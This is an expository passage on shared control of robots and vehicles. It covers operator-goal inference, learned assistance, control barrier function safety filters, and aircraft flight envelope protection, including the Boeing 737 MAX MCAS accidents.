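A machine that shares a handle with an operator may pull it towards the wrong target, so it has to find out what the operator wants before it can help. It could ask, but people often can't state a goal precisely enough, such as exactly where an object should go. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) therefore infer the goal from the commands the operator is already giving.

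Most earlier systems assisted with a goal only once it was probable enough. On a crowded table, this can take until the hand has almost reached the object, when the operator hardly needs help. Javdani and colleagues noticed that a machine can often help before it has identified the goal, because one movement can bring the hand closer to several objects at once.

### Helping before the goal is certain

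The algorithm starts from a finite list of goals, such as the objects on a table, and gives each a probability. It assumes that the operator has one of these goals and keeps it until the task is done.

For every command, the machine works out how efficient that command would be for each goal. Let E_g(x, u) be the extra cost of command u at position x, compared with the best possible command for goal g. The model of the operator is

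p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(−E_g(x, u)),

which means that people mostly choose efficient commands and make small mistakes more often than large ones. Bayes' rule then combines all the commands so far:

p(g | u_1, …, u_t) ∝ p(g) · p(u_1 | x_1, g) · … · p(u_t | x_t, g).

Suppose a cup on the left and a plate on the right are initially equally likely goals. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.) The operator pushes the joystick left, which has no extra cost if the goal is the cup and an extra cost of 0.5 if it is the plate. The likelihoods are 1 and 0.61, so the probability of the cup rises from 0.5 to 0.62. After four such commands, it is 0.88.

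This formula uses only the operator's commands. If it also counted the arm's movement as evidence, the machine would move the arm towards the cup because the cup seemed a likely goal, and this movement would make the cup seem even more likely.

Finally, the machine chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost over all goals:

minimise Σ_g p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a).

Q_g is the cost of the action plus the cost of the rest of the movement if g is the goal. Suppose the cup and the plate are both 30 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the cost is the time to arrive. The best action is then the average of the two directions, weighted by probability. At even odds, the sideways parts cancel and the hand moves straight ahead at 95% of full speed. If the probability of the cup is 0.88, the hand also moves left at 24% of full speed, while a system that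 waited for 90% confidence would not yet have moved. But if the hand is exactly halfway between the two objects, the directions cancel completely at even odds, and the machine can't help until the operator does something that makes one goal more likely.

An exact solution would also consider actions whose only purpose is to reveal the goal, which makes the calculation too slow for a robot that has to respond at once. Hindsight optimisation instead assumes that the goal will become known at the next time step, which lets the algorithm run 50 times a second. The machine therefore never moves the arm just to test what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for shared control because operators keep giving commands and find it frustrating when a machine uses them as a source of answers.

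The method also evaluates the movement that results from both commands, whereas linear blending averages the commands without checking the result. So it can in principle avoid the collision described in the previous section, which came from averaging two safe commands. The experiments did not test this, because their cost function measured only the distance to the goals and ignored obstacles.

### Faster assistance that some people disliked

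Javdani and colleagues first compared their method, hindsight optimisation, with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in a simple grasping task. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less.

Even so, they leaned towards blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), although with ten people this could be chance. They also felt significantly more in control with blending. One admitted being a little faster with the new method but wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the recordings, some participants who liked the new method let the arm do most of the work and gave only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against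 the arm, even when it was heading for the right object, because it approached in a way they had not planned.

The other experiment on shared control used a harder and more realistic task. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to spear one of three bites of food on a plate. The joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time, so they pressed a button to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The analysis included 22 of the 23 participants.

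Blending gave no help 69% of the time, because its confidence level took 29.4 seconds on average to get high enough. With hindsight optimisation, people needed only 18.5 seconds for the whole movement. They also succeeded more often than with blending or direct control, and eight of the 22 people never switched modes. Full autonomy was faster still, but its success rate was no higher.

This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending, although they again felt less in control with it. Javdani and colleagues think the timing of the help explains the difference. The task began with its tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, which took several mode switches. Hindsight optimisation turned the fork at once, because every bite required it, while blending started to help after people had turned it themselves. In the grasping task, little rotation was needed, and blending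 supplied it when it was useful.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people ranked it below direct control on average (again not significantly). Several complained that they could not choose their food, and one did not get "the marshmallow I wanted". People also judged failures differently depending on whether they or the robot had control. Five of the eight people who saw the autonomous robot miss a bite blamed the algorithm, but only two of the 19 who missed under direct control commented on their own performance.

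In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The robot inferred which box the person would take next so that it could choose a different one. With hindsight optimisation, it never came within 8 cm of a person's hand, whereas a robot that committed to a prediction was that close 0.44% of the time. But the robot moved more slowly with hindsight optimisation, and the whole job took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6. People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a near-collision of this kind and did not otherwise differ between methods.

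These results suggest that measuring speed is a poor substitute for asking people what they want from an assistant. They also conflict with the algorithm's assumption that people choose their commands as if the robot gave no assistance, because the participants who let the arm do the work had clearly changed how they used the joysticks.

### Operators change their strategy

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) studied this change. Twenty-four participants used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles that drifted across a screen. The ball could cross the window in less than a second, which made it hard to control unaided. Each participant played for one minute under direct control, one minute with the ball following the average of their command and the machine's, and one minute with the machine alone moving the ball. In the last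 case, the keys only changed the machine's estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

More assistance led to more popped bubbles, and players pressed the keys least when the machine moved the ball alone. Players reported moving along diagonals or aiming for bubbles near the edges under direct control, whereas with assistance many steered towards a group of bubbles and left the rest to the machine. The recorded key presses confirmed that their behaviour had changed.

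When a player steers towards a group of bubbles rather than a single one, the machine still interprets the command as evidence for one bubble on its list. The player gets a good result anyway, having learned how the machine responds to such commands. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the machine has inferred the goal correctly. Aronson and Short tested this more severely in a public place, asking people to pick up a cup with a robot arm while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards the wrong goals. Participants learned to compensate and still reached the cup.

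This adaptation is unsurprising, since the tracking experiments showed that human operators also adapt to changes in an ordinary plant. Some designers have included it in their models. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), the robot estimates how willing a person is to change their goal in response to its movements. In the experiment, the team performed better than with a robot that strictly followed the person's preference, and people still trusted the robot. According to Javdani and colleagues, though, the model requires too much computation when positions and movements are continuous.

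### The assistance as the plant

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) examines what kind of system the operator has to control once the assistance is running, whereas the usual question is how well the machine models the operator. This system, the operator's plant, consists of the robot and the assistance together. Its state includes the robot's position and the probabilities the machine assigns to the goals. The operator cannot see these probabilities.

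With two goals, A and B, a single number describes these probabilities:

ℓ = ln(p(A) / p(B)).

This is called the log-odds. It is zero when both goals are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. Under Bayes' rule, each command multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two likelihoods. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + v(t), where v(t) = ln(p(u_t | A) / p(u_t | B)).

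Engineers call a system like this an integrator, because its state is the running total of its inputs. A bathtub without a drain is another example. Its level depends on all the water that has gone in, and stays constant when the tap is off.

In the example with the cup and the plate, each command to the left added v = +0.5 to ℓ. After 20 of them, ℓ is 10 and the probability of the cup is 99.995%. If the operator then decides to take the plate, each new command lowers ℓ by 0.5, so it takes 20 commands to return to even odds. Until then the machine keeps helping with the cup. The longer an operator has pursued one goal, the longer the machine takes to switch to another, even if the robot is the same distance from both.

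The remedy Aronson and Short propose is to let the old evidence fade:

ℓ(t) = k·ℓ(t−1) + v(t), with k between 0 and 1.

This is a leaky integrator, a bathtub with a small drain. With k = 0.9, the log-odds after 20 commands of +0.5 are

0.5 · (1 − 0.9^20) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.39.

After n commands of −0.5, ℓ is 9.39 · 0.9^n − 5, which is 0.55 for n = 5 and just below zero for n = 6, so the operator now needs six opposite commands instead of 20. The machine also remains less certain, because ℓ never exceeds 5 however long the operator steers towards the cup, which keeps the probability it assigns to the cup below 99.4%.

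The leak is a disadvantage when the operator stops giving commands. In the ordinary version, the machine retains its estimate of the goal and finishes the movement, as some participants in the grasping study relied on it to do. In the leaky version, ℓ falls from 4.39 to 1.53 after ten steps without a command, and the probability that the cup is the goal falls from 99% to 82%. The choice of k also depends on how often the machine updates. At 50 updates a second, k = 0.9 would halve the evidence in about 0.13 seconds, and k would have to be about 0.986 to halve it in one second.

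Aronson and Short proposed the leaky version without testing it on users, and there seem to be no published user tests since. The user study in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) used a suitable task, in which participants steered a robot towards one item of stationery on a desk and in some trials switched to another on the way. Comparing several values of k in trials where people switch items, and in trials where they keep their goal but stop giving commands, would show whether the faster change of goal is worth the forgetting.

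### Where the robot can no longer go

The same analysis reveals movements that the operator cannot produce. Suppose that the operator's commands affect only the machine's probabilities, as when the machine moved the ball alone in the bubble game. Two goals are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the robot is at (1, 1), above the midpoint between them. The direction to the left goal is (−0.71, −0.71) and the direction to the right goal is (0.71, −0.71). The machine's movement is a weighted average of these:

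p·(−0.71, −0.71) + (1 − p)·(0.71, −0.71) = (0.71·(1 − 2p), −0.71).

The operator can control how far the robot moves left or right by changing p, but the vertical part is always −0.71, so no command moves the robot upward. An "up" command is equally bad for both goals, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

Aronson and Short describe this limit using the Pareto frontier and the convex hull. The machine only takes actions on the Pareto frontier, the set of actions that cannot be improved for one goal without making another worse. Moving upward is worse for both goals than moving downward, so the machine never does it. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the goals, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The assistance moves the robot towards this region and keeps it there. With two goals, the region is the line between them, and a robot on this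 line can only move along it. With three goals at the corners of a triangle, a skilled operator could in principle steer to any point inside by balancing the probabilities, but could not leave the triangle.

The operator then cannot reach an object outside the region if it is missing from the list. The limit is less strict if the operator's own command also acts on the robot. In the example, adding a full-speed upward command to the machine's movement gives an upward speed of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, so the robot moves in the right direction at less than a third of its normal speed.

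Something similar happened in the feeding experiment when the camera located a bite of food slightly wrongly. People tried to correct the fork's position, but the assistance kept pulling it back to the wrong place. Better inference would not have helped, because the machine had already identified the right bite. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the machine should detect such corrections and reduce its assistance.

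Since the machine's probabilities are part of the operator's plant, the operator could control that plant better by seeing them. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) used augmented reality to show people which goal the machine had inferred and what path it planned to take. People who saw this found the system more predictable and were more willing to hand over control. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) conveys the same information through the robot's movement. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the most efficient path towards the tissue does not reveal which object the robot has chosen, so people keep steering even when the robot has inferred their goal correctly. With this method, the robot takes a less efficient path that points more clearly at the tissue, so the operator can relax or object early.

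### Learned assistance

All of these methods need someone to specify a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. Reddy and others (2018) tried to replace both with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. As Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) describe it in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, the network received the robot's state and the operator's command, and learned to choose actions that performed well and stayed close to that command.

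This method had no fixed model of the operator, so it dropped the assumption that people act as if nobody were helping them. It could also work from raw commands without a list of goals, and then it had no accumulated log-odds to reverse. But it performed better when a separate step inferred the goal and passed it to the network. The complaint about control also remained. Yousefi and colleagues note that users feel less comfortable with this kind of assistance, including Javdani's, even where it improves performance.

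A designer also has to decide how far the machine may depart from the operator's command. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) try to avoid setting this limit by hand. Their method, interventional diffusion assistance, replaces the operator's command only if the machine's alternative is better for every possible goal.

The alternative comes from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples. Yoneda and others (2023) had trained such a model on the actions of an expert program, with all information about the goal removed. The system adds some noise to the person's command and then lets the model clean it up, which shifts the command towards something an expert might have done. In Yoneda's version this happens all the time. McMahan and colleagues add a test before each action:

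A = average over all goals of sign(Q(machine's action) − Q(person's action)).

Q here estimates the reward an expert would collect after taking the action, so higher is better. The sign is +1 if the machine's action is better for a goal and −1 if it is worse. The machine intervenes only if A = 1. If there are nine possible goals and the machine's action is better for eight and worse for one, A = 7/9, so the machine follows the person's command.

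Eight people tested this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags appeared at different places, and only the player knew which place was the target. Each person played 90 rounds alone, 90 with the diffusion model always active and 90 with the interventions, without being told which was which.

| | Landed on target | Landed elsewhere | Crashed or flew away | Ran out of time |
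|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Model always active | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Model intervenes selectively | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The constantly active model prevented crashes but often kept people from landing where they wanted, or from landing at all. Selective intervention allowed slightly more crashes but far more successful landings. People also felt they influenced the spacecraft about as much as when they flew alone. In this game, at least, better performance no longer came with lower satisfaction.

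The game suits the method particularly well because tipping over is bad wherever the flags are, so the machine can correct the worst mistakes without knowing the target. In the feeding task, turning the fork downwards is also bad whatever the target, but the right choice between two bites depends on which one the person wants, so the method would not help with that choice.

McMahan and colleagues also prove that the interventions do not harm a nearly perfect operator and that a very poor one does at least as well as the model. The proof does not cover the many operators in between. It also measures each action by what an expert would achieve afterwards, while in practice the same person continues to fly. The method does not infer which goal the person has, but its test still needs a set of possible goals. If the set is unknown, the machine can sample artificial goals. In a simulated reaching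 task, this raised a noisy operator's rate from 1.6 to 2.9 targets per minute, but an expert's rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0.

Because the method keeps no running total of evidence, the operator can change goals without having to outweigh evidence for the old one. However, some directions can again become unreachable. With goals at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the robot at (1, 1), moving up is bad for both goals. If the model proposes moving down, that proposal passes the test every time, and an operator who wants to reach something above the robot will never get there unless the machine includes it among the possible goals.

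### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Recent work therefore focuses on where the possible goals come from. The growing role of generative AI is one of the main subjects of a 2025 survey by Hagenow and colleagues, and most of the new methods use generative AI or other large pretrained models.

A camera can compile the list of possible target objects while the robot is running. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* tested this approach with 18 people on three tasks, against direct control and a system that knew all the objects' positions beforehand. In one task, the target stood behind two other objects, which tends to mislead systems that infer the goal from the direction of movement. In another, a person kept putting new groceries on the table while the robot stored the drinks, so any list made at the start would soon have been out of date. A camera removes the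 need to know the objects in advance, but identifying an object may not show what the person wants to do with it, such as whether to lift a cup, fill it or push it aside.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses this with a language model and a particle filter. The filter represents probabilities with a changing sample of candidate goals, so it can drop goals that no longer fit the operator's commands and add new ones. Twelve people shared control of a robot arm with this system and with existing methods. The new system inferred their goals more accurately than CASPER, a competing system that also uses a language model, and spent more of its time helping and less on inference. The researchers put printed markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison. At home, the robot would have to recognise objects without markers, and recognition errors would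 add to the errors the study measured.

A machine can also do without the list by using a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Assistron* (2026) combines such a model with joystick commands. Participants had to rearrange objects to match a picture that the robot could not see. They gave joystick commands for 41.7% of the time and voice commands for 14.8%, and the robot worked alone for the remaining 43.5%. Spoken instructions bring back the explicit communication that Javdani and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a sentence such as "put the cup on the left" can change the goal at once, without a long series of opposite joystick commands.

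*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* warns that learned methods of inferring intent struggle with intentions outside their training data, and that it is hard to see why they fail. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) addresses the first problem by updating the assistance after every interaction, so that the robot learns from unexpected obstacles. In a study with 20 people, this helped participants complete the tasks faster. However, the plant the operator controls changes as the robot learns, so the operator may need to adjust a strategy that used to work.

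*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) compared its own method with an older one that combines hindsight optimisation with forces pushing the robot away from obstacles. Participants called the older method "too aggressive" and felt that the robot had a mind of its own, much as a participant in the grasping study had said eight years earlier. The new method helps very little while the robot is far from any goal or obstacle, and more when it is about to reach a goal or hit an obstacle. All participants found this level of help suitable. In the feeding task, though, the new method would have given very little help at the start, when people wanted it most.

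*SAPS* (2026) arbitrates directly between the operator's command and the finished action of a vision-language-action model, without inferring the operator's goal. This works with models whose internal calculations the designer cannot access, and there is no goal estimate for the operator to correct. But the machine again has to combine two separate commands, and the average of two safe commands can be unsafe.

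## Safety limits that override the operator or the machine

Since the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, engineers often add a final check that tests only whether the command is safe, regardless of the operator's or the machine's goals. The environment enters this check as a constraint, a set of states that the plant must not leave.

### Virtual fixtures

The virtual fixture, a wall or guide that exists only in software, is the oldest form of such a constraint in remote manipulation. *Diffusion-based Virtual Fixtures* (2024) credits the idea to Louis Rosenberg, who published it in 1993 and compared it to a ruler that helps a person draw a straight line. According to *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019), he tried several designs in a task where people placed pegs remotely. Some fixtures guide the tool along a path, and others keep it out of a forbidden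 region, such as the tissue around an artery.

The simplest wall is a spring. *Visual-Inertial Telepresence for Aerial Manipulation* (2020) describes walls of this general kind for a flying robot's arm. If the operator tries to move the arm through one, artificial forces resist the movement, and the operator feels them in the handle. But a spring gives way. If it has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the operator pushes with 10 newtons, the tool ends up 1 cm behind the wall. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.)

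A surgical robot needs a strict limit on where its tool can go. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) describes a method in which the computer chooses, at each step, the movement closest to the surgeon's command that keeps the tool on the permitted side of a virtual wall. If the tool is 3 mm from the wall and the surgeon commands a movement of 5 mm towards it and 4 mm along it, the tool moves 3 mm towards the wall and 4 mm along it. The surgeon can therefore slide the tool along the wall but not push it through.

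This rule lets the tool approach at full speed until the last step. That is acceptable for small, slow movements, but a heavy vehicle has to start braking much earlier.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a way of deciding how early. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. A command is allowed if

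h' + γh ≥ 0,

where h' is the rate at which h would change under that command and γ is a positive number. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a plant that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The safety filter then picks the allowed command closest to the operator's:

minimise (u − u_h)² subject to h' + γh ≥ 0.

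*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, calls this "minimally invasive". The filter needs no estimate of the operator's goal, and it works equally well on commands from the operator, the machine, or a blend of the two.

Take a robot on a straight line whose operator sets its speed directly, so that x' = u. There is a wall at 10 m. With h = 10 − x, h' is −u, and the condition becomes

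u ≤ γ·(10 − x).

Let γ = 0.5. At 8 m the robot may drive forward at no more than 1 m/s, so the filter cuts a command of 3 m/s to 1 m/s. A command to reverse passes unchanged. If the operator keeps pushing forward, the robot is 74 cm from the wall after two seconds and 1.3 cm after ten, but it never reaches it.

The choice of γ determines how the filter feels to the operator. For an operator who drives at 3 m/s towards the wall:

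| γ | Filter intervenes at | Braking at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 m from the wall | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 3 m | 3 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 6 m/s² |

The larger γ is, the later the filter intervenes and the harder it brakes. If the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², the real robot cannot brake as hard as the last row requires, and the proof no longer applies to it. The state must then include speed, and h must include the stopping distance. Finding a function h for which an allowed command always exists is often the hardest part of the design. Some designers avoid this problem by letting the filter violate the constraint with a penalty, but they lose the guarantee.

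The filter also does not help the robot reach its goal. If a blended command steers the robot toward the middle of an obstacle, the filter may simply stop the robot in front of it.

### A wall in the wrong place

Suppose the machine's map puts the wall at 12 m when it is at 10 m. At 8 m the filter now allows 2 m/s. At 10 m it still allows 0.5·(12 − 10) = 1 m/s, and the robot drives into the wall. The mathematics is correct, but it guarantees only that the robot will not pass 12 m, so avoiding the wall depends on an accurate model of the environment.

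Safety filters usually allow for estimation error by subtracting the largest possible error from the margin. If the map shows a wall 12 m away but may be off by 2 m, the filter treats the wall as if it were 10 m away. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) describes this as inflating the obstacle, and obtains the error bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method whose bounds hold with a chosen probability. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably strengthened filter keeps the plant in the original safe set if the errors are small. With larger errors, the filter can guarantee only that the plant stays in a bigger set, which may include states the designer wanted to exclude.

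*Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses radar because it directly measures how fast an obstacle is approaching. Engineers can check the radar's precision before they deploy the robot, so its error bound is easier to trust than one based on an assumption they can't check about how fast an unknown object might move. The bound does not cover missed detections, though. With the values used in the paper, the radar must detect an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s before it comes within 1.46 m.

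A safety filter can add a margin around an obstacle whose mapped position is inaccurate, but not around one that is missing from the map. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses missed hazards for robots that have to recognise unsafe areas from context. It models the probability of detecting such an area from a given position and derives a bound on the probability that the robot travels safely, rather than a guarantee that it will.

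Learned perception makes the errors harder to bound. A neural network that estimates positions from sensor data may be accurate in scenes like those in its training data and much less accurate elsewhere. A fixed safety margin is then either too small for unfamiliar scenes or too large for familiar ones. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) adjusts the safety filter to the network's uncertainty. Safety then depends on the estimate of that uncertainty, which can also be wrong.

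### Experiments with people

A simulation is weak evidence that a safety filter works if the filter never has to intervene. In *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that stayed within a limit of 0.9 radians throughout. However, its target never went beyond 0.8 radians and its largest error was 0.034, so the simulation tested the filter much less severely than human operators would.

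In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people to steer a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, once with a safety filter and once without. Most participants rarely used joysticks. The filter changed a person's command only as far as necessary to keep the robot in a set of states from which some available command could always keep it safe. Its designers had calculated this set in advance instead of using a barrier function. The filter could also choose between different ways around an obstacle.

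Nobody collided when the filter was on. People also finished faster with it, although for runs without the filter the comparison counted only collision-free driving. They reported less workload and felt that the robot followed their commands better. One participant said that without the filter, "I tend to choose more conservative route". The filter therefore changed behaviour even where it did not intervene, because people who trusted it took shorter paths closer to the walls. Those who used the filter first were then slower without it, which Chaubey and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of reliance.

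The simulated maze had no hidden walls. A second test, on a real arm, shows how uncertainty about position reduces the room to move. The operator moved a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, which left 6.5 mm on each side. Allowing for position errors of up to 3 mm reduced this clearance to about 3.5 mm. If the errors could have reached 7 mm, the filter would have had to treat the passages as closed.

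How a filter intervenes also matters. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 83 people drove in a car-racing simulator for ten minutes. Of these, 29 had a filter that took over completely at the last possible moment, 29 had one that made early, gradual corrections, and 25 had none. The gradual filter let each step use up at most 30% of the remaining safety margin.

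It intervened more often than the last-moment filter, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but its changes to the driver's commands were smaller on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers had almost no failures with it and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and not significantly less than those with no filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Judging them only by how often they intervened would therefore favor the last-moment filter, which drivers liked less.

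This filter learned its safety margin by trial and error in the simulator over three weeks. When it searched all possible commands for the best one, the results were not safe enough, so Oh and colleagues restricted it to commands between the driver's own and those of a learned emergency policy. The restricted filter worked well in practice, but the mathematical guarantee applies to an exact safety function, and the network only approximates one. In the final five minutes without assistance, drivers who had used either filter were slightly slower than the others. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with the reliance seen in the maze.

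Of these studies, only *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the danger of blending the human's and the machine's commands. It applies a barrier-function filter after the blend. In simulated runs through a narrow frame, the arm averaged 44.1 collisions with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 with a penalty for getting close, and 16.8 with the filter. With moving obstacles, the arm had slightly more collisions with the filter than with the penalty (2.1 versus 1.6), although it spent less time in contact. A "hard" constraint can still fail because the program approximates it from one step to the next and ignores the obstacles' speed.

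Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put cubes in a basket. Assistance without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no assistance. Adding the filter reduced collisions, but the fewest occurred with the filter and no goal assistance. Some participants liked the filtered assistance best and others preferred plain manual control, but no difference in their ratings was statistically significant. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) reported a similar result with a legged robot. Nine of ten people preferred the assisted version for long shifts, but it was not significantly safer.

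### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners have used such limits, called flight envelope protection, for decades. The envelope is the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which an aircraft can fly safely. It also limits the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has hard limits, which are safety filters. As long as its systems work normally, the pilot cannot bank it beyond 67 degrees, subject it to a load of more than 2.5 times its weight (2.5 g) or raise the angle of attack enough to stall, however far the stick moves. The Boeing 777, from 1995, has soft limits, which resemble the spring-like wall of a virtual fixture. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

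The main argument for hard limits is speed. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb at once. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find the limit by feel, and may stop short of it or go past it and stall. A frightened person can also push through a soft limit by mistake.

Those who favour soft limits answer that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Airliners must withstand 1.5 times their normal maximum load without breaking, so a pilot may have good reason to exceed that maximum and risk bending the aircraft. The standard example is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived towards the Pacific in 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1986 that the crew recovered at about 5 g and landed the damaged aircraft. At 250 m/s, the radius of the pull-out is about 1.6 km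 at 5 g and 4.2 km at 2.5 g, so a hard limit of 2.5 g might have been fatal. Defenders of hard limits reply that a limit on bank angle would have stopped the aircraft rolling over.

The same limit can both help and hinder a pilot within seconds. When an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, its stall protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without stalling. According to the NTSB's 2010 report, it also weakened his last commands to raise the nose before the aircraft hit the water.

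A more serious objection is that the filter relies on sensors, which can be wrong. In the wall example, if the robot is at 8 m but its sensor reads 13 m, then h = −3 and the condition requires u ≤ −1.5. The filter will drive the robot backwards at 1.5 m/s or more, whatever the operator does. Inflating the obstacle makes this worse, because the filter then treats even more positions as dangerous. Reacting to a false reading can also move the system towards a real limit, as when an aircraft pitches down towards the ground because its sensors falsely indicate a stall.

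In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down twice by itself. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, and the crew landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) found that one of three data units had sent brief false peaks in the angle of attack. The flight control computers should have rejected them, but their program could not handle several peaks at a particular interval. Redundant sensors therefore help only if the software that compares their readings can handle the fault that occurs.

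Boeing's approach lets the pilot resist such a fault, but also lets the pilot make a fatal mistake. Which approach leads to more deaths depends on how often pilots exceed a limit when they should not, how often they need to exceed it, and how often the limit itself is wrong. All three are rare, and accident records make it hard to separate their effects from those of differences in training, routes and aircraft age.

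### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's philosophy did not protect the crews of two 737 MAX aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the angle of attack seemed too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

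MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced this to an earlier repair that had left the sensor miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept reversing it with the trim switches on the control column, but after he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

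MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The pilots had to reverse each MCAS movement in full, because any difference accumulated. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds.

In principle, the crew had the final authority. Two switches cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and another crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault. But the manuals did not describe MCAS to pilots. Pulling the column back, the most natural way to resist the system, stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, but Boeing had disabled this function for MCAS.

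Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees and its right one about 15. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but at high speed the air pressed so hard on the stabiliser that they could not turn it by hand. They apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (2022) named the repeated MCAS commands, caused by faulty sensor data, as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed about the role of MCAS but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce thrust.

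Boeing had relied on a doubtful model of the operator, even if the crew could have done better. The NTSB (2019) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS command without simulating the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, the same failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator, by which time MCAS could have completed its full movement.

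The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response is to leave the task to the pilots. This is acceptable because they are already flying by hand when MCAS is active. The new MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling the column.

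## Handing control from machine to human and back

The pilots of a 737 MAX are already flying by hand when MCAS switches off. A driver who has been reading while the car drove itself is in a much worse position, because they don't yet know what is happening on the road when the car gives them control.

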